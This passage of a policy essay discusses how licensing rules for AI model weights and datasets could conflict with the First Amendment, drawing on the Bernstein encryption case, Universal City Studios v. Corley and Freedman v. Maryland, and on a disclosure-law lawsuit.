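The distinction can also encourage irreversible releases. If developers need a licence to sell access to a closed model abroad but not to give away the same weights, they have a reason to give them away. A sensible rule would depend first on how dangerous the model is, and would be at least as strict about publishing a dangerous model as about exporting it privately.

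### Weights as speech

A rule that forbids publishing weights without permission may conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

The closest precedents concern software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export encryption programs. The government treated publishing source code online as export. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a final ruling after the government loosened the rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that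 unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed that code is speech, but held that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

Weights resemble the DVD program more than Bernstein's source code, because nobody reads billions of numbers for their ideas the way programmers read source code to learn a method. A law aimed at what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. Opponents could respond that researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them is part of how scientists share and check results. A court could take that argument more seriously if the government blocked a model because of the opinions in its output.

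In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required prompt licensing decisions and quick review by a judge. The Senate plan's right to go to court would help meet that standard, though a slow case could still outlast a model's useful life. A licensing law would be safer from constitutional challenge if it set a short deadline for regulators, defined the dangerous abilities precisely and made the government justify a refusal. Liability after release avoids a prior restraint, but it won't stop a catastrophe if the developer doesn't fear bankruptcy.

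Datasets have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than weights do, because many consist of writing and pictures that people can read or look at. A law that made the charity get permission before publishing its web pages would be close to requiring a library to get a license. Even disclosure rules face challenges. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop AB 2013, arguing that having to describe its training data violates its freedom of speech and takes its trade secrets. A requirement that curators remove material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child abuse, would be easier to defend, because the First Amendment doesn't protect that material.
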